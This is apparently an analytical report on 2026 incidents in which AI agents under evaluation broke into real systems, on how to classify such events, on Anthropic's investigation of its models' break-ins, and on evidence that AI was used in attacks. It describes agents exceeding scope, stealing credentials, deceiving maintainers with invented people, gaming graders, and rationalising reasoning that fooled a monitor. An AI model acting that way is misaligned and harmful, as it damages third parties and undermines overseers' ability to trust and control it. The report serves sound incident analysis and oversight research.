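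The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating this event, the OpenAI intrusion and Anthropic's disclosures as one phenomenon. It argues that they arose from "materially different circumstances and control failures" and that conflating them will lead to the wrong remedies. That seems right for the two cases described here. OpenAI's containment failed, while AISI had granted the access its agents misused, so a stronger sandbox alone would not have helped AISI.

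A third case affected Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's live website and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as intended, not a test of hacking ability. Safety rules written only for cyber evaluations would therefore not have covered this case.

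### Purpose and consent

Classifying an activity by its operator's purpose works well in the ordinary case, where an agent attacks only a closed range. It also correctly distinguishes OpenAI from the criminal whom Hugging Face first suspected. But judging by purpose alone would classify the whole Hugging Face intrusion as an evaluation, including the theft of credentials.

The operator's purpose also explained less and less of what the agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was "originally exploit challenge" but that "we've diverged". Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but many carried on for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. OpenAI learned something about its models, but much of the intrusion therefore added nothing to the score it had set out to measure.

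Purpose is even less help when the task has nothing to do with security. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents that tried to hack three public data providers in May and June 2026, including an Australian government health website. The agents were working on ordinary data-retrieval tasks and resorted to hacking when normal methods failed. The researchers saw no evidence that any attempt succeeded, and they linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. Whoever set those tasks wanted neither to test hacking nor to commit it, so classifying by purpose would make the attempts neither an evaluation nor a real operation.

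Unlike purpose, consent is a test the victim can apply immediately. Hugging Face could not know on 16 July what the intruder's operator wanted, but it knew that it had not agreed to an intrusion. The agents also entered four accounts on other online services without the holders' consent, although in two of them they did nothing but read. The consent test classifies all of these intrusions correctly, however benign the operator's aims were.

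An owner's consent makes an attack part of an evaluation only within the scope the owner agreed to. Relying on consent alone, without checking its scope, gives the wrong answer when the operator owns the target. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI was running the test and had told the agents to find and exploit flaws, so by consent alone the break-in would count as part of the evaluation. OpenAI treated it as a security incident because it had agreed to attacks on assigned targets, not on its own infrastructure.

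Public services also complicate consent. An open-source project invites strangers to propose changes to its code, and AISI's agent did propose one. The maintainers had agreed to receive proposals, but surely not malware endorsed by fictitious people. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. For a service open to anyone, such terms are probably the closest thing to written consent, although a breach can be trivial.

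### Isolation and instructions

Isolation seems to offer a physical boundary between a test and a real operation, rather than a legal one. An agent that can reach only simulated machines is in a test. When OpenAI's agents got out of their environment, the event changed from a test result into a problem for another party.

The criterion mislabels some of AISI's runs whichever way one applies it. All 122 runs had internet access, and in 112 of them AISI found no action outside the scope. If an open connection turns a run into an operation, those 112 runs are wrongly labelled operations. If only an escape counts, the other ten are wrongly labelled evaluations, because AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox. A strict rule would also forbid some tests that evaluators consider necessary. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is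 at times critical to a realistic evaluation, since real attackers use the internet too.

Evaluators can also be mistaken about whether an environment is isolated. OpenAI's first announcement called its environment "highly isolated". Irregular, which tests models for several developers, unintentionally left internet access available in one of its evaluations.

The Irregular case is the main difficulty for classifying by what the agent was told. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. Anthropic's models had been told the same. Irregular had invented a company as the target, but its name matched a real domain. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Judged by their instructions, they were still in an evaluation, but Irregular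 reports that they exploited vulnerabilities, extracted credentials and gained access to a production database whose owner had no part in the exercise.

Even here the instructions were not entirely misleading, since they included the internal addresses where the models should find the target. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed within those addresses. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A model that left those addresses arguably departed from its instructions, whatever it believed about the internet.

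The Hugging Face case is easier to classify by looking at the agents' instructions. One agent reasoned that it had been asked to "exploit target, not external HF", and another called the action "arguably unauthorized". Both statements show that the assignment did not cover Hugging Face and that at least some of the agents recognized this.

AISI's prompt named the range's networks as in scope and several other systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI intended to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, so anyone classifying the event has to decide whether that intention or the prompt's wording counts. The maintainers of the open-source project knew of neither, so an agent's instructions seem to be better evidence about fault than about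 whether an event was only a test.

### Effects

Real losses are the most obvious sign that an event was more than an exercise, and Hugging Face clearly suffered them. Failed attempts are harder to classify. Judged by effects alone, AISI's agents did almost nothing, though one of them made a sustained effort to deceive real people into accepting malicious code. An attempt that causes no harm can still have an effect. AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, describes a suspicious member of the public who ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

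Google applied something close to an effects test in 2026. In May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during tests run by Irregular. Google knew by July but, as Willison recounts from press reports, did not disclose the intrusions until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Its reason was that the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. That is a fair argument about severity but a poor one about whether an incident took place, because an incident does not require damage, and in one case the model had guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. Google was also judging harm to other companies, not to itself.

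Effects also take time to establish. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. If it had waited for a full account of the effects before calling the event an incident, it would have had to warn its users later.

### Whether an evaluation can also be an incident

Much of this disagreement disappears if "evaluation" refers to what somebody was doing and why, and "incident" refers to what happened to a system or its owner. AISI uses the words this way when it describes declaring a security incident within a routine evaluation of 122 runs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, filed the same evaluation as *Incident 1633* (2026). Willison combines both ideas in the tag "accidental-cyberattacks", defined as cases where a lab was testing a model's capacity for attack and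 the model "inadvertently performed a real attack". The tag also covers some cases outside that definition, such as agents that edited wikis or filled in visa forms.

A bill in the US Congress takes the opposite approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report a short list of grave events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Read literally, this means that nothing that happens during a structured test is reportable. Yet when the two sponsors introduced the bill, they cited the Hugging Face breach, which happened during structured testing, as an example of the danger. The mismatch may be because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

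Such an exclusion is sensible because red teams try to make models misbehave, and developers might test less if every finding, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command in a simulation, counted as an incident. But this reasoning applies only to behaviour within the scope of the test. An exemption limited to in-scope results would protect red teams just as well, without also exempting an intrusion into a company that never agreed to take part.

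Purpose is therefore the better guide to whether an event was an evaluation or an operation, and the scope of consent is the better guide to whether it was an incident. On that reading, OpenAI was conducting an evaluation, and Hugging Face suffered an incident. An intrusion by a criminal gang would be both an operation and an incident, while a penetration test that stays within its agreed scope is neither. The Epoch events were part of an evaluation for Trajectory Labs and also an incident for Epoch.

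| Case (2026) | Operator's purpose | Owner's consent | Isolation | What the agents were told | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Measure cyber capability | None | Intended, but the agents got out | To exploit an assigned target | Private data and credentials taken, machines rebuilt |
| AISI, July | Measure cyber capability | None for attacks outside the range | Internet access open by design | Which systems were in and out of scope, with no rules for the internet | Main attempts failed, no harm found |
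| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, October | Test alignment | None apparent | Agents could reach a live website | — | Site probed, staff impersonated, no private data accessed |
| Irregular's name clash | Measure cyber capability | None from the real site's owner | Intended, but misconfigured | That they had no internet access | Credentials extracted, production database accessed |
| Data-retrieval agents, May to June | Retrieve public data | None for hacking | Access restrictions, which the agents bypassed | To find ordinary data | No attempt seen to succeed |

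## Assigning the cause: attacker, test set-up or model

When an AI agent breaks into a system it should have left alone, the cause may be an attacker who directed it, a fault in how somebody set up its task, or the model itself. What needs fixing depends on the cause. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published a definition of a "control incident" that separates attackers from the other two causes, but it is much less useful for telling a faulty set-up from a faulty model. Anthropic had to decide between those two for four break-ins by its Claude models, and it changed its conclusion within six weeks.

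### What counts as a control incident

The voluntary *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures count only if they are meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, so an agent that ignores its operator's house style has not caused a control incident. Switching off its own activity log probably would be one. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models.

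An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition applies regardless of what the agent intended or believed, so an agent that makes an honest mistake can cause a control incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) covers the same guidance, but its phrase "rogue AI agents" suggests a motive that the definition does not require.

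The operator's policies can be "explicit or implicit". A list of out-of-scope systems in the prompt is explicit. An implicit policy is one the operator relied on without writing it down. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents no rule against inventing people to vouch for malicious code, but few would say that it had therefore allowed this. Including implicit policies means that an action is not permitted just because the prompt doesn't forbid it. The drawback is that, after an incident, an operator can cite an implicit policy that nobody could have known about beforehand. The agencies reduce this problem by advising operators to state the task's scope and any restrictions or rules of engagement clearly in agents' instructions.

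The guidance defines agents but not operators, which matters when several parties share control. Suppose a customer orders an agent to attack a rival company, which the agent's developer prohibits. The customer runs the agent and ordered the attack, so on the most natural reading this is not a control incident, even though the agent broke the developer's policy. The same reading applies when a criminal runs an agent and tells it what to attack.

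A control incident "may or may not affect an external party", and it can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use. The break-in by OpenAI's agents to the company's own research cluster in July therefore qualifies whether or not it affected anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a milder example, in which Claude got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Whether that is "significant" is a matter of judgement, because the agencies set no threshold and left severity scores to future work.

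The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A hacking test with an accidental internet connection that the agent never uses would qualify. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) applied the term more loosely to two events of its own, including a theft that had succeeded. In March, outside attackers stole a key that gave paid access to AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit, and in May attackers probed METR's public infrastructure. Neither event is a near miss under the agencies' definition, because the risk came from outsiders and not from an agent escaping its operator's control.

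### Why a prompt injection counts as an instruction

When an agent acts on a prompt injection (text an attacker planted for it to read), the agencies count the action as instructed, because an adversarial source directed it. They treat an intentionally backdoored model (one that somebody secretly prepared to misbehave on a cue) the same way.

They do not explain why they separate prompt injections from uninstructed actions, but the separation makes practical sense. After a prompt injection, there is an attacker to find, and the operator needs to stop untrusted text from reaching the agent or steering it. After an uninstructed action, there may be no attacker, and searching for one wastes time, as it did at Hugging Face in July. Putting both in one category would also make it hard to use the number of control incidents to tell how often agents exceed their limits without outside interference.

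Arguably, the model is partly to blame, because a better one would have ignored the planted text. The agencies' wording leaves some room for this view, since they say only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. An agent might also obey a planted instruction to copy one file and then delete the rest without being told to. The distinction also depends on investigators finding the planted text, because without it an attack looks like a control incident.

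Instructions can also come from other agents. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, the model could find notes from other agents on how to carry out the attack. None of the production models tested went on to attack the simulated Hugging Face. If one had followed the notes, its instructions would have come from neither its operator nor an adversary in the ordinary sense. The attack would probably count as uninstructed, though the definition does not mention this situation.

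### Source and target

"Control incident" describes where an action came from (an AI system), while "cybersecurity incident" describes what the action endangered. An event can therefore be one, both or neither.

Earlier American work on AI incidents concentrated on AI as a target. SecurityWeek reported that a CISA exercise covered incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability "of the AI system", or of other systems and information connected with it. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for NIST's May workshop, Nelson (2026) also listed "victim or target" among the roles AI can play, and noted that this role met a working definition NIST shared with a CISA playbook. The workshop's report covers harms from unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST lists updating its incident response guidelines as future work.

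| | Cybersecurity incident | No cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Control incident** | Undirected agents break into an outside company, as at Hugging Face | A test agent files visa applications on a live government website |
| **No control incident** | Outside attackers steal METR's access key, or an agent attacks a system because of a prompt injection | An agent breaks into its assigned target inside a closed cyber range |

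The visa applications are the least obvious of these cases. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 non-immigrant applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. A department official told them that nobody had processed the applications and that no system had been "compromised or hacked". According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the applications were incomplete, and the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

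The operator evidently meant the agents to practise on imitation forms, so sending real ones went beyond the task. But anyone may open that form, and the agents reached no data they were not supposed to see. Under the first clause of the US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires danger to confidentiality, integrity or availability, this was probably not one. (A strict reader might reply that 20 false applications damage the integrity of the department's records.)

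It is harder to argue that the second clause doesn't apply, because it covers violations of law and of acceptable use policies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, described the conduct that Anthropic had reported to it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If that description is legally correct and applies to the visa forms, the example is also a cybersecurity incident and belongs in the top left cell. The agencies give less disputable examples, such as an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation.

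Whether the applications were "significant" is also debatable. Anthropic says its cases of this kind, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its four break-ins. If they fall below the threshold, they were at most near misses.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began looking for break-ins on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, using an AI agent because there were so many, and found three incidents by the next day. The search missed another set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

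Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. It did not establish how often milder cases occur, because Anthropic discovered the conduct on government websites only in late September, according to the task force's statement to Curi and colleagues.

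All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What else went wrong in the test | Effects outside the test | How the run ended |
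|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Administrator access to a third party's machine, settings changed, one person's information read | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Access to a production database, user records downloaded and altered | In the run studied most closely, the real service stopped responding |
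| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A document in the exercise referred to a software package that did not exist | 15 outside systems ran the model's malicious package, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model (one run) | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Access to one outside system, files downloaded | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

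Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them, so the number overstates the harm. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic's report of 9 September said that this took about 90 minutes and that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems, but the company corrected both details the next day.

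### Whether attacking the wrong target was "uninstructed"

In July, Anthropic argued that the attacks were consistent with the task it had given the models, since capture-the-flag exercises tell a model to break into another machine. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, made a similar point in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Gan said that an AI that receives a goal and chooses its own method will sometimes take actions that "technically satisfy the objective" but fall outside the intended scope.

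Whether the action was instructed depends on how specifically it is described. Anthropic had instructed the agent to break into a system to find the flag, but nobody had instructed it to break into this company. The agencies' definition does not specify how narrow the description should be, but the narrower one fits the rest of the definition better. Under the broader description, an agent in a hacking test could never cause a control incident by hacking, however far from the range it went, and the reference to implicit policies would have little purpose. The agencies also list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident, so an open connection does not by itself rule out a control incident when an agent uses it.

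A model falsely told that it has no internet access has some reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. But the same statement implies that the operator did not intend the model to use the internet, so real websites were outside the implied scope. Each prompt also named a target machine. Naming one target does not expressly forbid others, but a human contractor given the address of one building would not assume permission to enter its neighbours.

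The cause is clearer in some of the four cases than in others. Anthropic finds it plausible that the exercise's designers wanted Mythos 5 to publish a package, but isn't sure. If they did, the model followed the intended plan in the wrong place. Opus 4.7's actions are harder to excuse because its reasoning described the target as a real website with real users. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it.

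On the narrower description, all four were control incidents, and they were also cybersecurity incidents because no owner had authorised the access. This classification rules out an outside attacker as the cause. It does not show whether the test or the model was at fault, because the definition covers agents that were misled and agents that were careless.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

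On 30 July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, but said the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that this belief was arguably reasonable given their prompts. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target.

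By 9 September, after studying the same three incidents more closely, Anthropic had concluded that the misconfiguration was only the immediate cause and that it had exposed two failings in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

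Anthropic also admitted that its July account should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September findings, still repeated the older explanation that the environment had accidentally misled the model "and the model believed it".

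### The resampling evidence

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, usually after editing its input at that point, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. If the model attacks because it treats the target as simulated, adding evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

Evidence that its target might be real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and made the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading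 the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish. Separate copies of the model saw each result without the rest of the run and rated 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of all actions.

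Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, about whether it had permission. It went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% after researchers added a registration record showing a long-established business. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of those interactions were read-only. A message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The model already treated the company as real, but it wrongly acted as if it had permission and almost never questioned this.

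The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, was unusual. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never did. Evidence that the company was real therefore affected the model only weakly, and the attack would usually have continued for at least a while.

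These experiments have limits. They used edited transcripts rather than the original environment, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the results of each action. The replays also start partway through a run, so a model may continue harmful behaviour because the transcript already contains so much of it. Anthropic found some support for this. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AI graders did most of the counting, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. It did not resample the Opus 4.6 incident.

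Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, a tool indicated that the environment was real. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence. The case against Mythos 5 therefore depends mainly on its behaviour, because an honest false belief would not explain why strong but inconclusive evidence made so little difference to its actions.

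### How much blame the set-up keeps

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But using a different model might also have prevented some of them. When researchers put other models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined the next harmful step every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. However, Opus 5 almost never stopped at the equivalent point in the research model's run. These results are also limited to single steps in another model's history.

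A simulated version of the tests gave a similar ranking. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software running these scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5's higher rates are good evidence that the model affects the outcome, but none of these percentages shows how often a model would attack real systems.

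The open connection was not the set-up's only contribution. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task, failed because of another misconfiguration, and tried seven more times before the run ended. When researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it found its target gone, and offered it a working way to quit without a penalty, it accepted within four turns every time. The lack of a working exit looks like a major cause for these two models. For Opus 4.7, one clear sentence about permission would probably have been enough. Mythos 5 is the strongest case for blaming the model, although a prompt that stated the scope might have helped even there.

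Attributing an incident to the model also implicates the developer that trained it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but it has found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

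Reliance on stated beliefs weakened the July account, and it can also defeat automated monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Investigators looking for the cause of an incident are therefore better off examining the actions before reading the model's explanations.

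Responsibility for oversight is still in dispute. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was supposed to review the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic did not answer the first question when the office asked it in August. If somebody had noticed the traffic and done nothing, the later incidents would look much more like a management failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations, but said its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

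So far the developer has been the main judge of whether its test or its model was at fault. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. It has access to transcripts from outside the periods in question and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and can be extended. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. METR had apparently published no findings on the four incidents by then, and it is unclear whether it has since.

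## What counts as evidence that AI was used in an attack

Anthropic could study its models' break-ins because it had the transcripts. A company attacked by a stranger has only its own logs, which record what the attacker's commands did but not who or what wrote them. A script that copies a database leaves the same traces whether a programmer or a chatbot wrote it. Evidence that AI was involved usually has to come from the company that runs the model, from inside the malware, or from the attacker's own files.

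### What a victim can see

Much of the AI use in an attack happens before the attack reaches its victim. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, conclude that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, to build malware and tools. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) that AI changes how people write malicious code but not how the code runs. None of the 405 samples that Unit 42 collected needed a new method of detection. Defenders can therefore catch such malware with existing methods, but detecting it does not show whether AI wrote it.

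Searching case files for mentions of AI does not work well either. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that carried an AI tag. Only 34 were genuine attacks involving AI. In 25 others, legitimate AI coding tools had set off alarms, and the remaining 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. The report then added four cases that Sophos analysts had come across separately. Of these 38 cases, 35 were attacks on AI products or their users, mostly fake installers for tools such as Claude. Attackers had apparently used AI themselves in only three cases, all of them among the four added by analysts.

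Some malware, however, contacts a model while it runs, and the victim's network can record the connection. LameHug, which attackers used against Ukrainian government targets in 2025, used a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate its commands. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* describes such outbound traffic as one of the few reliable signs of this kind of malware, although plenty of legitimate software contacts the same services. An attacker's behaviour can also reveal the use of an agent. Hugging Face recognised in July 2026 that an agent system had broken in, but could not tell which model the system used.

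### Four kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

An AI provider's logs are the strongest evidence, because they contain the attacker's requests and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware. When they had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A victim would have seen only a new version of the malware.

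However, each company's logs cover only its own models, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model offline leaves no logs with any provider. Logs can also implicate the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used an AI access key they had stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Logs are also weaker evidence of what happened on the targeted systems. The same group claimed it could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

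Prompts or calls to a model inside malware are nearly as good evidence of AI use. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, for access keys and built-in prompts. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found over 7,000 files containing keys. A key alone doesn't make a program malicious, so they also used a language model to assess the prompts' intent. They found MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it. A prompt in the code shows what a program was built to do, but investigators need a victim or a live attack to show that someone used it.

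Attackers' own files can show how a person and an AI system worked together. Sophos traced malware at a financial services company to a public code repository. The repository's history showed an account named "claude" making changes alongside a human's account over several days, and a planning document set out the malware's design. Sophos calls this its clearest case of AI-generated attack tools. Investigators seldom get such files, and they must also connect them to the attack, as Sophos did. Names in a code history can be faked, so the planning document and the day-by-day record are stronger evidence than the account name.

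Inference from style or speed is the weakest kind of evidence, but sometimes it is all that investigators have. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack program for a previously unknown flaw. Google believed criminals had developed the program with AI. The Next Web reported that it contained an invented severity score, tutorial-like explanations and textbook formatting. Google could not confirm AI use from its own logs because it did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The invented score is the strongest of these clues, since a human author has little reason to make up an official-looking rating. Tidy comments are much weaker evidence, because careful programmers write them too. The security company Arctic Wolf looks for other leftovers of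 AI use, such as citation marks from AI web searches.

Development speed is also hard to interpret. Unit 42 found seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware compiled within six days and took the pace as a sign of AI assistance. But a programmer can make a small change and recompile in minutes, so the number of versions means little unless we know how much changed between them.

In a ransomware case from 2026, Sophos found commands with comments describing each step, and an unusually methodical test of whether the attacker could write files. It considered both consistent with AI. The ransomware was so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note, and Sophos thought this might also be a sign of AI. If neat work and sloppy work both count as signs of AI, almost any attack could qualify. Sophos calls the evidence circumstantial and says nobody should treat it as proof.

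### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the antivirus company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. One of its researchers had found the program among new uploads to VirusTotal. He said in an ESET interview that the code contained fixed prompts and the name of the model that would receive them, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b. These are about the best evidence of AI use that malware can provide. The model would write scripts to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files.

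ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept and said it had not seen the ransomware in actual attacks. But its press release also referred to "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate", and some coverage left out ESET's caution. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* included the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

Researchers at New York University created PromptLock. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which they built to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. It starts from a machine that the attacker has already infected, and it leaves out negotiating and collecting the ransom. The team uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking its academic origin, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created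 AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. After the team contacted ESET, the company added a correction on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET had lacked evidence of who wrote the program or why. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reported that all ESET knew about the file's origin was that a user in the United States had uploaded it. One clue that the author was not a criminal was a Bitcoin address in a prompt, reportedly linked to Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. An attacker could hardly have expected to collect a ransom sent there. Unit 42 now lists unusable payment addresses among the signs of research code, along with detailed debugging messages and a single upload from a university or security company. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a criminal's unfinished program might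 also contain a placeholder address.

Research code is common in public malware collections. Of Unit 42's 405 samples, only 12 turned up on its customers' protected computers, and most of the rest were prototypes, security teams' own tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the 12 are also poor examples of AI use. One was a fake recipe app, and Unit 42 included another because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. However, the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, two months before the PromptLock announcement, so they don't show how many newer samples criminals have used since.

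### Thirteen, eighteen or twenty-four campaigns

The number of AI-enabled attacks a researcher counts also depends on what evidence they accept. For *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) searched public threat reports for campaigns in which attackers had probably used language models, and catalogued 24. They needed realistic material for a benchmark on attacks split into harmless-looking requests and sent in separate sessions. They graded the evidence of AI use in each campaign, and the campaign names in their appendix show roughly what each grade contains.

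| Evidence of AI use | Campaigns | Running total | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly observed, in a company's platform records or in model calls by deployed malware | 13 | 13 | Extortion of 17 organisations with Claude's help; malware that queried a model during live attacks |
| Inferred by a vendor, or seen only in malware that nobody has observed in use | 5 | 18 | Coral Sleet, Tycoon2FA, COINBAIT, PROMPTFLUX, MalTerminal |
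| Unconfirmed | 6 | 24 | Two aggregate statistics, a market for criminal chatbots, a generic technique, two conventional attacks |

The number of AI-enabled campaigns is 13, 18 or 24, depending on the standard of proof. Thirteen is the safest figure, although some of those cases are scams rather than intrusions. In one, fraudsters used ChatGPT to create forged documents and fake legal-service personas.

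The count of 18 is harder to interpret because the five additional cases are uncertain for different reasons. Coral Sleet, Tycoon2FA and COINBAIT were real operations in which a vendor inferred that the attackers had used AI. PROMPTFLUX and MalTerminal definitely call a model, but nobody has seen either used in an attack. Adding only the three operations gives 16 real attacks that probably involved AI.

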